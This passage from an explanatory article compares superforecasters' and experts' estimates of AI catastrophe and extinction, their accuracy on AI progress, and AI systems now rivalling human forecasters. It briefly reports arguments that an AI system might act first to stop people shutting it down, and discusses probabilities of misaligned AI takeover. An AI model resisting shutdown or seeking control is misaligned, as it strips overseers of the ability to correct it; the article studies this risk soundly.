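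This 6% is consistent with the 1% for Carlsmith's argument because it is conditional on AGI having arrived and covers another 130 years. The question also covered any loss of control, whether or not all six premises were true. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, though this again combines two medians.

The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%. The standard for AGI is stricter because it must do every job cheaply, while an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks. Software that outperformed the best hackers and strategists but couldn't do a nurse's work would meet the APS standard but not the AGI one. APS systems also only had to be feasible, whereas AGI had to exist. Carlsmith accepts that the forecasts are compatible but doubts that these differences justify so large a gap.

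### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the panel's view, because he hadn't found the written reviews persuasive and didn't know how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly suggests that a talent for forecasting current events may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

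Still, Carlsmith thought he had to lower his estimate a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so. He also saw a weakness in his first reason. Good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh the arguments, which is hard to put into writing, so their numbers could be better than their explanations. An unconvincing review therefore wouldn't be enough to dismiss the forecast behind it.

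By contrast, members of Samotsvety, another team of strong forecasters, in 2022 put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at about 25%. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI, which could mean that they know more about it or that they were more worried to begin with. The 1% is therefore one panel's view and doesn't represent skilled forecasters in general.

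### Later forecasts on AI progress and policy

Good Judgment is not known to have repeated the study, so its numbers reflect the panel's views in spring 2023. Superforecasters in other research have since come to expect more from AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that in the first round of its survey, in 2025, superforecasters most often thought AI would probably be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth round, their most common choice was "technology of the century". The survey involved a different group and a different question, so its results can't be used to update the 12% or the 1%, but they are a reason not to treat those figures as current.

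Malcolm Murray, a superforecaster who works on AI risk management, thinks that people in AI make too many predictions and too few forecasts. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* (2026), he describes a forecast as an analysis in which the forecaster starts from a base rate and considers what would raise or lower it. A prediction, as he uses the word, is made without this analysis. His examples of predictions include 1950s researchers' expectation that they would solve general AI in a summer, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would be able to replace radiologists within five years.

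The distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply to AGI, which has never existed and so has no obvious base rate. Murray's examples also involve people who expected too much too soon, whereas the superforecasters in the institute's survey had to raise their expectations. Murray applies superforecasters' methods to groups of AI experts, who write down their reasons, read one another's and revise their estimates. A superforecaster joined one session to challenge experts on cyber and biological risks.

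Murray had also written about AGI in an essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily in March 2025. According to *Superforcasting the future of AI* (2025), a blog post about the essay, he separates "input" definitions, based on the mental tasks a system can perform, from "output" definitions, which seem to concern its effect on the economy. Good Judgment's $25-an-hour test is closer to the first kind. A system could pass it well before businesses change how they work, so two people who agree about the technology could give very different dates for AGI if they used different definitions.

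The public crowd on Good Judgment Open answers narrower questions with early deadlines. *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* closed in November 2025. The crowd gave OpenAI 29% and "Another organization", the correct answer, 28%, for a Brier score of about 0.65. Giving all seven answers equal probability would have scored a worse 0.86, so the crowd had some useful information, but not much. *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions. Google led the test in early February 2026 with 38.3%.

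Other questions are about regulation. In early 2026 the crowd gave a 72% chance that a court would block at least part of California's law on frontier AI by 10 October (Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025)). It gave a 35% chance that a proposed ballot measure that could affect OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit would get enough signatures that year (Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will the proponent of the California Public Benefit AI Accountability* (2025)). Such questions test forecasters within months, which Carlsmith's premises can't do. But these estimates don't come from superforecasters, and a good record on court cases wouldn't show that someone can judge the risk of losing control of AI.

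The company has also considered how soon AI will compete with its own forecasters. In a survey from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected to calling the superforecasters "bullish". Many of them thought the result would mean little, because the human forecasts date from 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions, often about weather, sports or finance, where plentiful data helps them. With so many systems taking the test, one might also beat the score by luck.

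In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, therefore called for a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. The company has an obvious interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, and it is also building its own AI forecasting tools. But the institute that runs ForecastBench confirmed that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common, a problem a direct contest would remove. When Hatch wrote, no leading AI company had accepted his invitation.

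## How accurate superforecasters are about AI

Nobody can yet score the AI forecasts of Good Judgment's panel, because its questions run to 2070 and beyond. But other superforecasters have answered AI questions that have since closed. The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran, not Good Judgment. The superforecasters who took part had earned that title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments.

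### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

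The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Later dates, up to 2100, were too far off for this, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" instead. Participants also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. There is some evidence that people who do well at this are also accurate over short periods, but nobody knows whether the same is true over long ones.

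A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for superforecasters and AI experts:

| By | Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | Catastrophe from AI, experts | Extinction from AI, superforecasters | Extinction from AI, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
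| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. Those with high estimates pointed to engineered diseases and said that an AI system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once.

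Four months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because forecasts so far ahead were unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

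The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. Both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI was about five times their estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons.

### Their record on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

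The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models on competition mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects, and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
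| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure is too simple because the results aren't independent: faster improvement in language models would explain all of them. The superforecasters probably made one big mistake, and the experts made a smaller version of it.

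Superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but by less than the experts did.

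Neither group did well against simple rules. The typical participant didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

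An earlier test had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, superforecasters from Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

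Newer forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

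Todd, a writer on AI, expected faster progress than most forecasters did but still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. The experts' worst miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

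Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the conclusion favors his own view, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Many of the forecasters' misses also had the same cause, which was not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. But his ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the two earlier tests, so it is probably not just a result of which forecasts he chose. He also reports that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

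### What the errors imply about extinction

Someone can be wrong about how soon AI will become powerful and right about what it will do then. The institute's survey after the tournament helps to separate the two, because it asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. These are the medians among people who answered:

| Extinction risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
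| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, and still six times as high with it. So even superforecasters who had been sure that AGI was coming would have been far less worried than the experts, and their mistake about speed explains only a small part of the disagreement. But the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that AGI in 2030 might be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, because it would leave less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

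Moving the end date to 2200 narrows the gap much further, to little more than twofold. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics therefore seem to expect serious trouble from AI eventually.

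If the superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's effects will arrive, as well as how quickly its abilities will improve, some of the risk they place after 2100 belongs before it. So far, they have clearly underestimated only the growth of AI's abilities and revenue. Their forecasts about jobs and growth have been correct, which is evidence against moving much of the risk earlier, though those forecasts cover only a few years.

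Their long-range forecasts are also unstable. In the survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A few months later, Good Judgment's panel gave 40% for the same date, using a similar definition. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, points out that superforecasters in the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. That is higher than their 13% for AGI by 2070, although fewer people answered the Bostrom question.

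Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Among the tournament's participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. The group of 22 looked for questions closing by 2030 that would bring the two sides together, and they expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence, favouring the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by just 1.03 to 1.

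In the superforecasters' favor, they matched specialists in the specialists' own fields, and people who study AI risk may have chosen the subject because it already frightened them. Participants who were best at reciprocal scoring also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put catastrophe by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. But that fifth was only five people, and superforecasters may score well on this measure because they belong to a small community and know one another's opinions.

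The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI results, and superforecasters made the same kind of error in three separate exercises. Superforecasters also have no obvious base rate for AGI. The experts therefore deserve more weight on questions about what AI will be able to do within a few years, though even their estimates are probably too low. Neither group has a record that justifies much confidence in its forecasts about extinction.

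### Superforecasters against AI models

AI models now compete with superforecasters at forecasting. The institute's ForecastBench tests the models on the probabilities they give for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, while its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

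In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, these results fit parity better than an AI lead. On market questions, however, Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

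The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these systems with the superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. Hatch therefore treats parity as a hypothesis until an AI laboratory accepts his challenge to a direct contest, with common scoring rules and enough questions for a clear result. He says nobody has run such a contest on hard subjects such as geopolitics and strategic risk. Koehler has no known public view on this dispute or on the comparison with experts.

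Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is a strong objection, because teamwork and frequent updating were central to their success in the original tournament. The company also objects that an AI system might just copy the market prices it sees. One model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

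Hatch's company also owns the trademark "Superforecaster", which adds to its commercial interest in the result. That doesn't make him wrong, and the institute warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results are known. Good Judgment has already objected that forecasts from another single round would also go out of date.

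The objection about copying applies to the superforecasters as well as the AI systems. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none reliably beat the market price they were given. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their tie on market questions may mean only that both stayed near the same prices.

Good Judgment answers that its forecasters can beat a market. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which an AI system did no better than market prices. The company says superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. They were right, but the gain was tiny, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.013 instead of 0.

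The forecasting site Metaculus already runs a contest much like the one Hatch wants, in which AI bots and its hand-picked Pro Forecasters answer the same questions. *Not So Fast* cited the Pros' large lead as evidence that humans forecast better, but that lead has since almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual humans still took the top four places that season, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

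Hatch says Metaculus Pros aren't superforecasters, whose strength comes from a trained and diverse team. So the exact contest he asks for still hasn't happened. But the Pros are strong forecasters, and he offers no evidence that superforecasters would beat them. The Metaculus results make it harder to believe that superforecasters still have a large lead over AI.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup (Scott Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI won the summer cup, the first to win in any season (*Artificial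 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

Winning a single fifty-question cup depends a lot on luck. When Alexander checked the summer standings, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen to about 40th. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027.

AI systems can match superforecasters in general without being good at forecasting AI. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one within months. He also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Carlsmith's argument depends on conditional forecasts, and the experts Alexander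 spoke to thought top superforecasters were still better at them than AI systems.
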